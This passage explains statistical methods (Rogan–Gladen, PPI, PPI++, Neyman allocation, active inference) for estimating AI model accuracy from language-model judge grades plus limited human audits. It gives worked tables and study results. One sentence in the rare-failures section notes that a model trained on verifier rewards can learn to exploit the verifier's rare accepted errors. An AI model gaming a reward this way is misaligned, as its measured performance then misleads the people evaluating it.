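The table compares the methods when 200 randomly chosen answers are audited and only the judge has graded the other 9,800. It applies the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues to the example judge and two different models. The *effective sample size* is the number of gold labels that would give the same precision on their own.

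| Method | Standard error, 50% of answers correct | Effective sample size | Standard error, 95% correct | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 0.035 | 200 | 0.015 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.046 | 116 | 0.037 | 35 |
| PPI | 0.031 | 257 | 0.023 | 90 |
| PPI++ | 0.028 | 316 | 0.014 | 235 |

For the model that gets half of its answers right, a 95% interval extends about 7 percentage points either way with gold labels alone, 9 with Rogan–Gladen, 6 with PPI and 5.5 with PPI++. With PPI++, the judge's 9,800 extra grades therefore narrow the interval by only about a fifth, as much as about 116 additional human labels would. That still saves useful time if an expert needs ten minutes per answer.

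The figure of 316 also follows from a formula in Kim's paper. With equal audit probabilities $\pi$ and $N$ answers in total, the effective sample size $n^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n^*} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,(1-\rho^2)\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between gold labels and verdicts. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.375. If the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the effective sample size would rise only from 316 to 320, because the 200 audits would still limit how well the team knows the judge's errors.

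### Why Rogan–Gladen can be worse than ignoring the judge

With the same 200 audits, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is less precise than a plain average of the gold labels, even though it also uses the judge's grades. This is because it uses the audits only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It does not use the share of audited answers that are correct, which is direct evidence about the model.

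The next table shows what each method gives for three possible audited samples. In all three, the judge passes 60% of the unaudited answers, the true share is 50%, and PPI++ uses a weight of 0.61.

| Audited sample | Gold labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 correct (90 passed), 100 wrong (30 passed) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 110 correct (99 passed), 90 wrong (27 passed) | 55.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 53.2% |
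| 100 correct (90 passed), 100 wrong (35 passed) | 50.0% | 45.5% | 47.5% | 48.5% |

In the middle row, the sample contains too many correct answers. The Rogan–Gladen estimate doesn't change, because the judge's error rates are the same as before. In the last row, the sample has the right number of correct answers, but the judge passed five more wrong ones than average. This moves the Rogan–Gladen estimate by 4.5 points, while the estimate from the labels alone stays at 50%. Both kinds of chance error are common with 200 audits.

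Rogan–Gladen is so sensitive to the second kind because it divides by J, which multiplies an error in the pass rate by 1/J and the variance by 1/J². Errors in the estimated sensitivity and specificity grow in the same way. For the example judge, with a J of 0.6, the variance is multiplied by 2.8. A judge with a sensitivity and a specificity of 60% each has a J of 0.2, which multiplies the variance by 25. If that judge grades a model that gets half of its answers right, Rogan–Gladen with 200 audits has a standard error of 0.175, five times that of the gold labels alone. At the J of 0.09 that Fiedler measured for one judge in biology, the variance would be multiplied by more than 120.

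Rogan–Gladen leaves out evidence that is almost independent of the evidence it uses, so a team can combine the two. The variance formulas in Chen and colleagues imply that, in large samples, PPI++ is as precise as the best weighted average of the gold-label estimate and the Rogan–Gladen estimate. The effective sample sizes in the first table add up to 200 + 116 = 316 for the weaker model and 200 + 35 = 235 for the stronger one.

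Rogan–Gladen alone is more precise than the labels alone only when the judge is quite accurate. With a very large number of judge grades, the squared correlation between labels and verdicts must be above one half, and in the example it is only 0.375. Lee and colleagues show that if a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, they must both be above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. If both are 90%, the method is more precise than the labels when the true accuracy is between 17% and 83%.

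Lee and colleagues tested whether seven recent judges met the condition, using human votes on Chatbot Arena for comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where judges agree with people more often, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite its lower precision because it remains valid when the share of correct answers differs between the audited sample and the target population. When the audited answers are a random sample, as they are here, that advantage doesn't matter and PPI++ is the better choice.

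### Scores with more than two levels

Many judges grade answers from 1 to 5 instead of pass or fail, and PPI works the same way with these grades. If a judge's average grade is 3.8 and people grade the audited answers half a point lower than the judge does, on average, the corrected average is 3.3.

With more than two grades, the Rogan–Gladen correction requires the team to estimate how often the judge gives each grade to items of each true grade. A six-grade scale has 30 such error rates, instead of the two needed for a two-grade scale. Lee and colleagues simulated such a case with 1,000 items, 200 audits and a judge that avoided extreme grades. The judge graded 312 items "weak accept" when the true number was 250, and the correction reduced the count to 265. The corrected counts also varied much more between repetitions than the raw counts. If a grade is rare, the team might have only a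 handful of audited examples from which to estimate its error rates.

PPI++ applies one weight to the judge's whole scale, so it treats each step as equally informative. This can waste information when the steps are uneven. For example, a grade of 3 might indicate a much better answer than a 2, while a 2 is hardly better than a 1. Chen and colleagues simulated judges with uneven scales like this. All of the corrected intervals contained the truth about as often as they should, but the narrowest came from estimating the average gold score separately for each grade or from fitting a flexible curve. This refinement is probably worthwhile only if there are enough audits at each grade.

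### Tests with simulated and real judges

Lee and colleagues tested whether intervals around the Rogan–Gladen estimate contain the true value at the stated rate. Their interval accounts for uncertainty in the pass rate and in both error rates. It also adds one imaginary right verdict and one imaginary wrong verdict to the audited correct answers, and does the same for the audited incorrect answers. A judge that happens to pass all ten audited correct answers then has an estimated sensitivity of 11 out of 12, or 92%, instead of 100% with no uncertainty.

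In the simulations described earlier, with 200 audits for each set of 1,000 test items, this interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. However, the interval is wide. At a true accuracy of 50%, the variance formula gives about 10 percentage points either way, compared with 7 for 200 gold labels alone. The simulations also used exactly 100 correct and 100 wrong audited answers, a split that a random sample would provide only on average.

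The researchers then corrected GPT-4.1-mini's win rates for the six Chatbot Arena models, with users' votes as the gold labels. In each of 100 trials, a random 10% of the pairs served as the audited sample and the other 90% as the test set. The correction brought the average error close to zero for every model.

| Model | Share of 95% intervals containing the true win rate | Average length of the interval |
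|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-13B | 96% | 0.193 |
| Claude-v1 | 95% | 0.262 |
| FastChat-T5-3B | 97% | 0.256 |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 0.210 |
| LLaMA-13B | 99% | 0.267 |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 0.178 |

The intervals' coverage matches or slightly exceeds the stated level, but the intervals are too long to distinguish similar models. Users preferred GPT-4's replies in 85.0% of its comparisons and Claude-v1's in 78.6% of its own. This 6.4-point difference is much smaller than either interval, each of which is more than 20 points long.

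Ranking the models involves the same trade-off. Lee and colleagues counted how often each method put all six models in the right order.

| Judge | Share of pairs audited | Right order, raw scores | Right order, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

When Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the judges, biases in their raw scores changed the ranking of the models, so the correction helped. GPT-4.1's raw scores already ranked the models well, and with few audits the correction mostly added noise. The correction became worthwhile with four times as many audits, partly because the raw ranking got worse, probably as a result of the raw scores covering fewer pairs. Someone who only wants to know which model is better may therefore do well not to correct a good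 judge's scores, but needs some audits to find out that the judge is good.

Chen and colleagues compared Rogan–Gladen with the other corrections and proved that, for pass/fail verdicts from an imperfect judge and a random audited sample, PPI++ is the most precise in large samples, followed by PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. Their simulations used 2,000 items, of which about 20, 100 or 200 had gold labels. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, 70% or 80%, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. At 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

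They also used more recent votes from Chatbot Arena to compare Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and the judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2. The researchers treated a random 10% of the votes as gold labels and repeated the split 1,000 times. In several cases, the interval around the raw score never contained the true win rate.

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval |
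|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

Because a win rate can only lie between 0 and 1, the Rogan–Gladen intervals are almost uninformative. They are far wider than those in Lee and colleagues' experiment, even though both studies used human votes from Chatbot Arena and labelled a tenth of them. Weak judges are one likely reason. Estimated J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 across the six combinations of judge and model pair, perhaps because Claude Opus 4 and its opponents were closely matched, with true win rates between 45% and 52%.

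Chen and colleagues did not include an estimate from the gold labels alone in this comparison. For the 41 to 49 labels in each trial, the usual formula gives a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ intervals. In theory, PPI++ should be at least as precise as the gold labels alone, but only in large samples. With so few labels and such weak judges, averaging the human votes would have worked at least as well as any of the corrections.

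## How many audits are needed?

The number of audits needed depends mostly on how precise the result must be and how closely the judge's verdicts follow the gold labels. The number of answers the judge grades matters much less, though it is the easiest to increase.

### From a margin of error to a number of audits

Suppose first that there is no judge. If half of a model's answers are correct, the gold labels have a variance of 0.25. A 95% margin of error of $m$ either way then takes

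$$n^* = 0.25\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

labels. A margin of five percentage points takes 385 labels, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

Kim takes $n^*$ as the target and works out how few human ratings can reach the same precision when a judge has graded all $N$ items. Rearranging her equation for the effective sample size gives the number of audits:

$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}$$

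In Kim's example, an investigator wants the precision of 200 human ratings, and earlier data suggest that $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between gold labels and verdicts, is 0.7. If the judge grades 2,000 items, 65 audits are enough. If the investigator can do 100 audits, the judge needs to grade no more than 400 items.

As $N$ grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the number of audits approaches $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. The first 2,000 grades reduce the requirement from 200 audits to 65, so further grades could save at most five more. With a weak judge, even the early grades save few audits. For a target of 100 ratings, Kim calculates that doubling the graded items from 200 to 400 reduces the audits from 95 to 92 if the squared correlation is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 if it is 0.8.

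The judge in the running example has a squared correlation of 0.375, so a team still needs at least 62.5% of the labels it would need without the judge. To match 200 gold labels, the team needs 126 audits if the judge grades 10,000 answers, and 125 if it grades an unlimited number. The table gives the number of audits needed for other margins, assuming PPI++ and a model that gets half of its answers right.

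| Margin of error, either way | Gold labels alone | Audits, 10,000 answers judged | Audits, unlimited answers judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 61 | 61 |
| 5 points | 385 | 244 | 241 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 695 | 667 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,650 | 1,501 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 9,382 | 6,003 |

The judge hardly helps in the last row if it grades only 10,000 answers, because even grading all 10,000 perfectly would only just estimate the model's long-run accuracy that precisely. Estimating the accuracy of just those 10,000 answers to the same precision would take about 3,750 audits.

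The Rogan–Gladen correction needs more audits than PPI++. Lee and colleagues say about 200 audits give an interval less than 0.1 wide when a judge with the same error rates as the one in the example passes 30% of the answers. The judge would pass 30% of the answers from a model that was always wrong, so the corrected score is zero and the interval cannot extend below zero. When half of the answers are correct, 200 audits give an interval about 0.18 wide. Narrowing it to 0.1 would take about 640 audits, compared with 385 gold labels without a judge.

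### Finding the correlation in advance

Kim's formula requires a squared correlation before the audit has taken place. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate it for pass/fail verdicts from the judge's sensitivity and specificity and the share of correct answers. In terms of J, the true share $\theta$ and the pass rate $p$, their result is

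$$\rho^2 = J^2\,\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}.$$

In the example, this is 0.36 × 0.25 / 0.24 = 0.375. If the same judge grades a model that gets 95% of its answers right, the squared correlation falls to 0.15, so the judge saves only 15% of the labels, even though J is still 0.6. The better model needs fewer labels to begin with because its answers vary less in correctness. A margin of two points takes 457 gold labels instead of 2,401.

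Developers often publish an $R^2$ for models that give scores on a continuous scale. If they calculated it from the size of the model's errors, it is never higher than the squared correlation, so planning with it leads to too many audits rather than too few.

If nobody has published suitable figures, the team needs a pilot study, but a small one gives only a rough estimate. With 50 audits of the example judge, the estimated squared correlation could easily range from about 0.2 to 0.7. A team aiming for the precision of 200 labels might then plan from about 65 to 170 audits.

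Overestimating the squared correlation does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the investigator in Kim's example carries out 65 audits, expecting a squared correlation of 0.7, but the true value is 0.375. The result is only as precise as 102 human ratings, and if half of the items are correct, the margin of error is about ten percentage points instead of seven. The interval would correctly be wider, but the investigator would find this out only after spending the budget.

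### Comparing two models

Often a team wants to know which of two models is better. It then has to choose the *power* of the comparison, which is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if there is one. The power analysis by Chen and colleagues covers this case too. If a team audits the same number of answers from models A and B, and a judge grades a very large number of both, the audits needed for each model are

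$$n = \frac{\sigma_A^2(1-\rho_A^2)+\sigma_B^2(1-\rho_B^2)}{(\Delta/2.80)^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference the team wants to detect, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each model's gold labels. The value 2.80 corresponds to 80% power in a test with a 5% false-positive rate.

Suppose one model gets 50% of its answers right and another gets 55%. Detecting the difference takes about 1,560 gold labels per model without a judge, and about 970 with the example judge. With only 200 audits of each model, a five-point difference would usually go undetected, with or without the judge.

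The team can do better by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers to each one, because a question's difficulty then affects both models and largely cancels out. In this *paired* design, the saving depends instead on the correlation between the difference in gold labels and the difference in the judge's scores. This correlation can be high when the ordinary correlations are moderate, or moderate when they are high, so a pilot for a paired study should measure it directly.

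Gao, Sicilia and Shi tested both designs in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), using six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. In each dataset, people had rated the output of 11 to 17 translation systems, and 25 to 35 automatic metrics had scored the same output. Using separate sentences for the two systems increased the variance of the PPI++ comparison by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. With a 167% increase, a team would need more than two and a half times as many human ratings to reach the same precision.

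Gao and colleagues also propose choosing an automatic metric by how much human work it saves. Their *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio* is the squared correlation for a paired comparison, averaged over all pairs of systems. A metric with a ratio of 0.4 saves about 40% of the human ratings. Even a metric that tends to give worse translations higher scores can have a high ratio, because PPI++ can give it a negative weight.

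This ratio ranked the metrics quite differently from the usual measures of whether a metric puts whole systems in the right order, and was closer to measures of agreement on individual sentences. The difference also matters for language-model judges. In Collot and colleagues' example of two judges looking for safety violations, judge A had a J of 0.61 and judge B had 0.49. But based on the counts in that example, both judges have a squared correlation of about 0.18, so either would save about 18% of the labels, and a team that wants to reduce auditing has no reason to prefer A.

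### The factor-of-two limit

A squared correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of audits. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge cannot reduce the number by more than half if it is no more accurate than the model it grades. Developers often face this limit with a new model, since it may well be better than any judge they have.

They first prove that no unbiased method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. This holds for pass/fail verdicts when the audits are a random sample and the method uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the answers. Using the judge can therefore multiply the effective number of labels by at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time but no more often than the model is right.

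This limit on the correlation comes from counting mistakes. Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 answers wrong, and the judge makes at least 500 mistakes of its own. When the judge passes a wrong answer, both have made a mistake. Apart from these shared mistakes, the model's mistakes are the wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the judge's are the correct answers that it rejects. Since the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model in total, it rejects at least as many correct answers as wrong ones, so a rejected answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

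In the best case, the judge rejects all 500 wrong answers along with 500 correct ones. Every answer it passes is then correct, but its verdicts don't distinguish correct from wrong among the 1,000 rejected answers, which account for 53% of the variance in the gold labels. The squared correlation is therefore 0.47, and each audit is worth 1.9 gold labels. That 1.9 rises toward two as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

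Most judges do worse than this. The example judge has an agreement of 0.89 when it grades a model that is 95% accurate, so the limit applies, and each audit is worth only 1.18 gold labels. When it grades the model that gets half of its answers right, the judge is more accurate than the model and the limit doesn't apply, but each audit is still worth only 1.6 gold labels.

Rogan–Gladen beats the gold labels alone only when the squared correlation is above one half, so with a random audit it can never beat them if the judge is no more accurate than the model. Lee and colleagues' 85% threshold comes from the same condition, because a judge with equal error rates has a squared correlation of J² when half the answers are correct.

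Dorner and colleagues measured the savings in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The savings factor was often well below two, and it reached two or more only when the leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

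Using a judge's probabilities instead of its pass/fail verdicts helped a little. With the probabilities that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each option, the factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. The factor stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge.

These models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a team uses. A more accurate judge helps only if it has improved relative to the model under evaluation. A judge can reduce the number of audits further when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to 20. Choosing which answers to audit can also help somewhat. The limit also applies to human judges. If crowd workers make more mistakes than the model, their labels have little value compared with those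 of experts.

### A study in which judges saved almost nothing

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested 33 configurations of language-model judges on workplace tasks. The judges included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4-mini and several open models, with various prompts and sometimes extra training. The gold labels came from an existing survey of workers in the United States. Each worker rated AI-written responses to tasks from an occupation they said they had experience in, on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant a response was just good enough to use without edits. The test set contained 4,501 ratings.

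The judges could partly predict which responses workers preferred. When two responses to the same task had different ratings in the survey, the best judge put them in the same order 65.8% of the time, counting ties as half. Of the 33 configurations, 25 reached at least 60%. However, a simple regression on the words in each response, trained on other ratings from the survey, reached 64.3%.

The judges' scores were often far from the workers' scores. Workers rated 61.1% of the responses as acceptable, while the judges rated between 3.0% and 97.9% as acceptable. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the fewest, and its scores averaged 3.2 points lower than the workers'. GPT-OSS-120B's scores averaged only 0.12 points higher than the workers', but it rated 78.4% of the responses as acceptable because many of its scores were close to the cutoff.

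Improving how a judge orders responses could even make its average scores worse. Lyu and Thompson gave one specially trained judge examples and had it score all the responses to a task together instead of one at a time. The share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 59.6% to 65.8%, but the correlation between its average score for each occupation and the workers' average fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The same reversal appeared in a second set of tasks and workers, and they had specified in advance what would count as a replication.

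Calibrating the judges against workers' ratings brought the estimated overall share of acceptable responses to within 0.1 percentage points of the workers' figure. But predicting the same probability for every response, without a judge, did about as well, so this match was not evidence that the judges were useful.

The best judge explained only 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings, so PPI++ can reduce the standard error by at most $1-\sqrt{1-0.085}$, or 4.3%. This is equivalent to needing 8.5% fewer labels, or 17 fewer out of 200. In practice, using the judges' original scores with an estimated weight changed the standard error by between −4% and +2%.

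Each response had only one rating, so some of the unexplained variance must come from differences between workers that no judge could predict. The judges may therefore be better at recognising quality than the 8.5% suggests. But a team that plans to collect one rating per response still has to average out those differences, so using the judge only slightly reduces the number of ratings it needs. The result may not carry over to mathematics or other work with clear right answers, where human labels are more consistent.

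### Very small audits

The formulas so far assume that the team knows the best weight for the judge. With few audits, a badly estimated weight can make the result less precise than the gold labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated this cost exactly. For normally distributed scores and an unlimited number of judge grades, they found that PPI++ reduces the variance only if the size of the correlation satisfies

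$$|\rho| > \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}.$$

This threshold is 0.2 with 27 audits and 0.1 with 102. The example judge, with a correlation of 0.61, would exceed it with five audits. A judge with a correlation of 0.09 would need 126 audits, and even with thousands it would save less than 1% of the labels. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the gold labels, PPI++ increases the variance only modestly, by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which is about 5% with 20 audits.

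Real data can require more audits than normally distributed data. Mani and colleagues tried PPI++ on data from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The correlation with the gold labels was 0.81. The formula gives a minimum of four audits for that correlation, but PPI++ needed about ten to become more accurate than the labels alone.

More seriously, the intervals can be too short. The usual calculation treats the estimated weight as the true one, so it always gives PPI++ a smaller variance than the gold labels alone, even when PPI++ is less precise. With 20 labels from the AlphaFold data, the PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone.

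*Cross-fitting* largely solves this. The team divides the audits into two halves, estimates the weight on each half, applies it to the other and averages the two results. In the AlphaFold experiment, the resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as those from gold labels alone. But each weight comes from half as many audits, so for normally distributed scores the threshold becomes $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$. A correlation of 0.2 requires more than 54 audits, and one of 0.1 requires more than 204.

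Gao and colleagues found a related problem when comparing translation systems. In simulations with few human ratings, the standard test with PPI++ too often reported a difference when there was none. They developed an alternative test that randomly swaps the signs of the score differences many times and checks how unusual the real result is. This test controlled false positives, but it assumes the score differences are symmetrically distributed, and it was less likely to detect real differences between systems.

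Mani and colleagues considered a range of plausible judges for pass/fail verdicts. With 20 labels, PPI++ was the best method for only some of these judges, but with 50 it was best for all of them. So with only a few dozen audits, the plain average of the gold labels is a sensible default unless there is already good evidence that the judge is accurate.

### Rare failures

A margin of a few percentage points is too wide for a failure that must almost never happen, such as a model giving dangerous medical advice. If people audit 200 random answers and find no failures, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true failure rate were certain to be zero.

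A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean audit. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of finding no failures in $n$ random audits is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 200 clean audits, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 150 failures in 10,000 answers. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean audits, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

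Even a model that meets the standard may fail such an audit. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half of the permitted 0.1%, the chance that all 3,000 audits will be clean is only 22%. After one failure, the upper limit is about 4.7/$n$, so the team would need roughly 4,700 audits in total, with no second failure, to rule out a rate of 0.1%. A team that plans for exactly 3,000 audits is therefore relying on the model being much safer than the standard requires.

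The same rule applies to accepted errors, except that $n$ counts only the audited answers that are wrong. To show that a verifier passes fewer than 1% of wrong answers, a team needs about 300 wrong answers, and the verifier must reject them all. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, a random audit would have to cover about 6,000 answers to find that many. Accepted errors matter most when the verifier provides rewards for training, because a model can learn to exploit an error that was very rare at the start.

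PPI++ does little to reduce these numbers. If only one answer in a thousand is wrong, the example judge still rejects 10% of the correct ones, so nearly all of its rejections are false alarms. Its verdicts have a squared correlation of about 0.004 with the gold labels, so PPI++ would save about 0.4% of the labels. A team looking for rare failures can gain much more by using the verdicts to decide which answers to audit, because the judge rejects 70% of the wrong answers but only about a tenth of all answers.

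## Which items should be audited?

When a team uses a judge's verdicts to decide which outputs to audit, the audited outputs are a biased sample. The team can draw conclusions about the other outputs only if it controls how it selects the audited ones.

### Known chances and weights

The rule is that every item must have a known, non-zero chance of an audit, and each audited item must count as one divided by that chance. If an item had a 1-in-10 chance, it stands for ten items. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, and Kim credits it to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The estimated number of failures is

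$$\hat T = \sum_{\text{audited } i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if item $i$ is a failure and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is its chance of an audit. A failure with a 10% chance turns up in a tenth of all possible audits and counts as ten each time, so on average it counts as exactly one. A failure with no chance of an audit never turns up, and no weight can make up for that. If reviewers simply pick whatever catches their eye, nobody knows the chances and nobody can calculate the weights.

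Auditing only the outputs that a judge flags as likely failures shows how often its flags are false alarms, but not how many failures it misses. Suppose a judge flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, and the team can audit 200. If the team audits only flagged outputs and finds 120 real failures, it learns that about 40% of the flags are false alarms. But the audit results would be the same whether the other 9,000 outputs contained no failures or thousands.

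Now suppose the team audits 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs, chosen at random from each group. Each flagged output has a 1-in-10 chance of being audited, so each one audited counts as 10 outputs, while each unflagged output has a 1-in-90 chance and counts as 90. If people find 60 failures among the flagged outputs and one among the unflagged, the estimate is 60 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 690 failures, or 6.9% of all outputs. Without the weights, the estimate would be 61 failures in 200 audits, or 30.5%.

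The estimate of 90 misses is very rough. One failure in 100 random audits is compatible with a true rate from about 0.025% to 5.4%, so the 95% interval for the number of misses runs from roughly 2 to 490. If people had found no misses, there could still be about 270. With 500 audits of unflagged outputs and five misses, the estimate would again be 90, but the interval would shrink to roughly 30 to 210.

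The best way to divide the audits depends on what the team wants to know. The table is for a team that wants to estimate the total number of failures, assuming there are actually 600 among the flagged outputs and 90 among the unflagged ones.

| Use of 200 audits | Flagged outputs audited | Unflagged outputs audited | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the flags | about 20 | about 180 | 177 |
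| Random sample, using the flags in the estimate | about 20 | about 180 | 127 |
| Equal split | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Best split | 71 | 129 | 96 |

The best split still assigns most audits to unflagged outputs, even though only 1% of those outputs are failures, because there are nine times as many unflagged outputs as flagged ones. A random sample would need about 340 audits to match this split's precision, even if the estimate used the flags.

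### Dividing audits between groups

The best split in the table follows *Neyman allocation*, a standard rule from survey sampling. The number of audits in each group should be proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the error in predicting its gold labels from the judge's verdicts. A group needs few audits if it is small or if the verdicts predict its gold labels well.

Kim applies this to language-model judges. In her example, a team has two groups of 500 items and wants the precision of 200 human ratings. The squared correlation between the judge's ratings and people's is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. The design with the fewest audits covers 6.5% of the first group and 12.1% of the second, or 94 audits in total (33 + 61). A design that audits 30% of the first group and 9% of the second is also precise enough, but it takes 195 audits because 150 of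 them are in the first group, where the judge already does well.

Careful allocation usually saves less than the gap between 94 and 195 audits suggests, because few teams would choose the 195-audit design. Auditing both groups at the same rate takes about 101 audits by Kim's formula. She compared the best allocation with equal rates across a range of cases and found savings of up to 12.9% when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, but barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

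The savings are small because the best audit rate rises only with the square root of the variance that the judge leaves unexplained. In Kim's example, that variance is 3.5 times as high in the harder group, but the best audit rate is only 1.9 times as high. Her formula also assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. Allocation matters more when the variation differs, as with the flagged outputs, where 60% of one group and 1% of the other are failures.

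For the judge in the running example, how audits are split between passed and rejected answers hardly matters, because the judge is wrong fairly often about both. The best split of 200 audits is 133 passed answers and 67 rejected ones, while a random sample would contain about 120 and 80. Using the best split instead of a random sample saves less than 2% of the audits.

Lee and colleagues divide audits in a different way, between answers that are actually correct and answers that are actually wrong. This suits the Rogan–Gladen correction, which needs the judge's error rate on each kind. Their procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, ten correct and ten wrong answers. If $m_1$ is the number of correct answers to audit and $m_0$ the number of wrong ones, the rule is

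$$m_0 \approx \left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}}\; m_1,$$

where $p$ is the judge's pass rate. More audits go to wrong answers if the judge often passes them or if its pass rate is low. In simulations with 200 audits, this rule gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

With the running example's true error rates, the rule assigns 93 audits to correct answers and 107 to wrong ones. The rule assumes that both error rates are close to zero, which is not true of this judge. The variance formula gives a best split of 79 and 121, but that would shorten the interval by only about 2% compared with 100 of each.

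The choice matters more when the model gets 95% of its answers right. Under the rule, the audit then includes 159 correct and 41 wrong answers, and the interval is about 20% shorter than with an equal split. But a plain random sample, with about 190 correct and 10 wrong answers, would give a slightly shorter interval than the rule does, because the formula's assumption doesn't hold for this judge.

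The team also doesn't know which answers are wrong until people have checked them. Finding 41 wrong answers from that model would take about 820 random audits. Auditing only the answers that the judge rejected would make the result meaningless, because every wrong answer in that group is one the judge caught, so its specificity would appear to be 100%. The rule is therefore most useful when a team already has labelled answers and is deciding how many of each kind to run through the judge.

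### Auditing where a model is uncertain

A judge may also give a probability that each answer is correct, and a team can use this to set a separate audit chance for every answer. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, developed a method for doing this. With 10,000 answers and about 200 audits, it works as follows:

1. A model predicts every gold label and gives a probability $p$ that the answer is correct. Its uncertainty is $u = 2\min(p, 1-p)$, which is 1 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.1 when $p$ is 0.95. For numerical scores, a second model predicts how large the error will be.
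2. The team makes each answer's audit chance proportional to its uncertainty, scaled so that the chances add up to 200. If the average uncertainty is 0.4, an answer with an uncertainty of 1 has a 5% chance and one with an uncertainty of 0.1 has a 0.5% chance.
3. The team mixes these chances with the 2% that every answer would have in a random audit. In an equal mix, the two answers have chances of 3.5% and 1.25%.
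4. A separate random draw for each answer decides whether people audit it. The total comes out close to 200, though rarely at exactly 200.
5. The team averages the predictions over all 10,000 answers and corrects the result with the errors that people found, each divided by that answer's audit chance.

The correction is the doubly robust formula from earlier, now with unequal audit chances. Writing $m$ for the prediction and $N$ for the number of answers, the variance of the estimate is

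$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[(y-m)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]\right).$$

An answer adds a lot to the variance if its prediction is far off and it has a small chance of being audited. Zrnic and Candès show that the best probability of auditing an answer is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error on answers of that kind. This is Neyman allocation applied to single items. Nobody knows these errors in advance, so the method uses the model's uncertainty as a substitute.

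They tested the method on three existing datasets. One was a Pew Research Center survey about Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's political messaging after the 2020 US election. A model predicted each person's answer from details such as age, education and party. The other two covered age and income in California, and protein structure. The table gives the share of labels saved for intervals of equal width.

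| Quantity estimated | Saved compared with labels alone | Saved compared with PPI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. PPI uses the same predictions but audits items at random, so the comparison with PPI isolates the benefit of choosing items. In three of the four cases, choosing items saved about a quarter of the labels.

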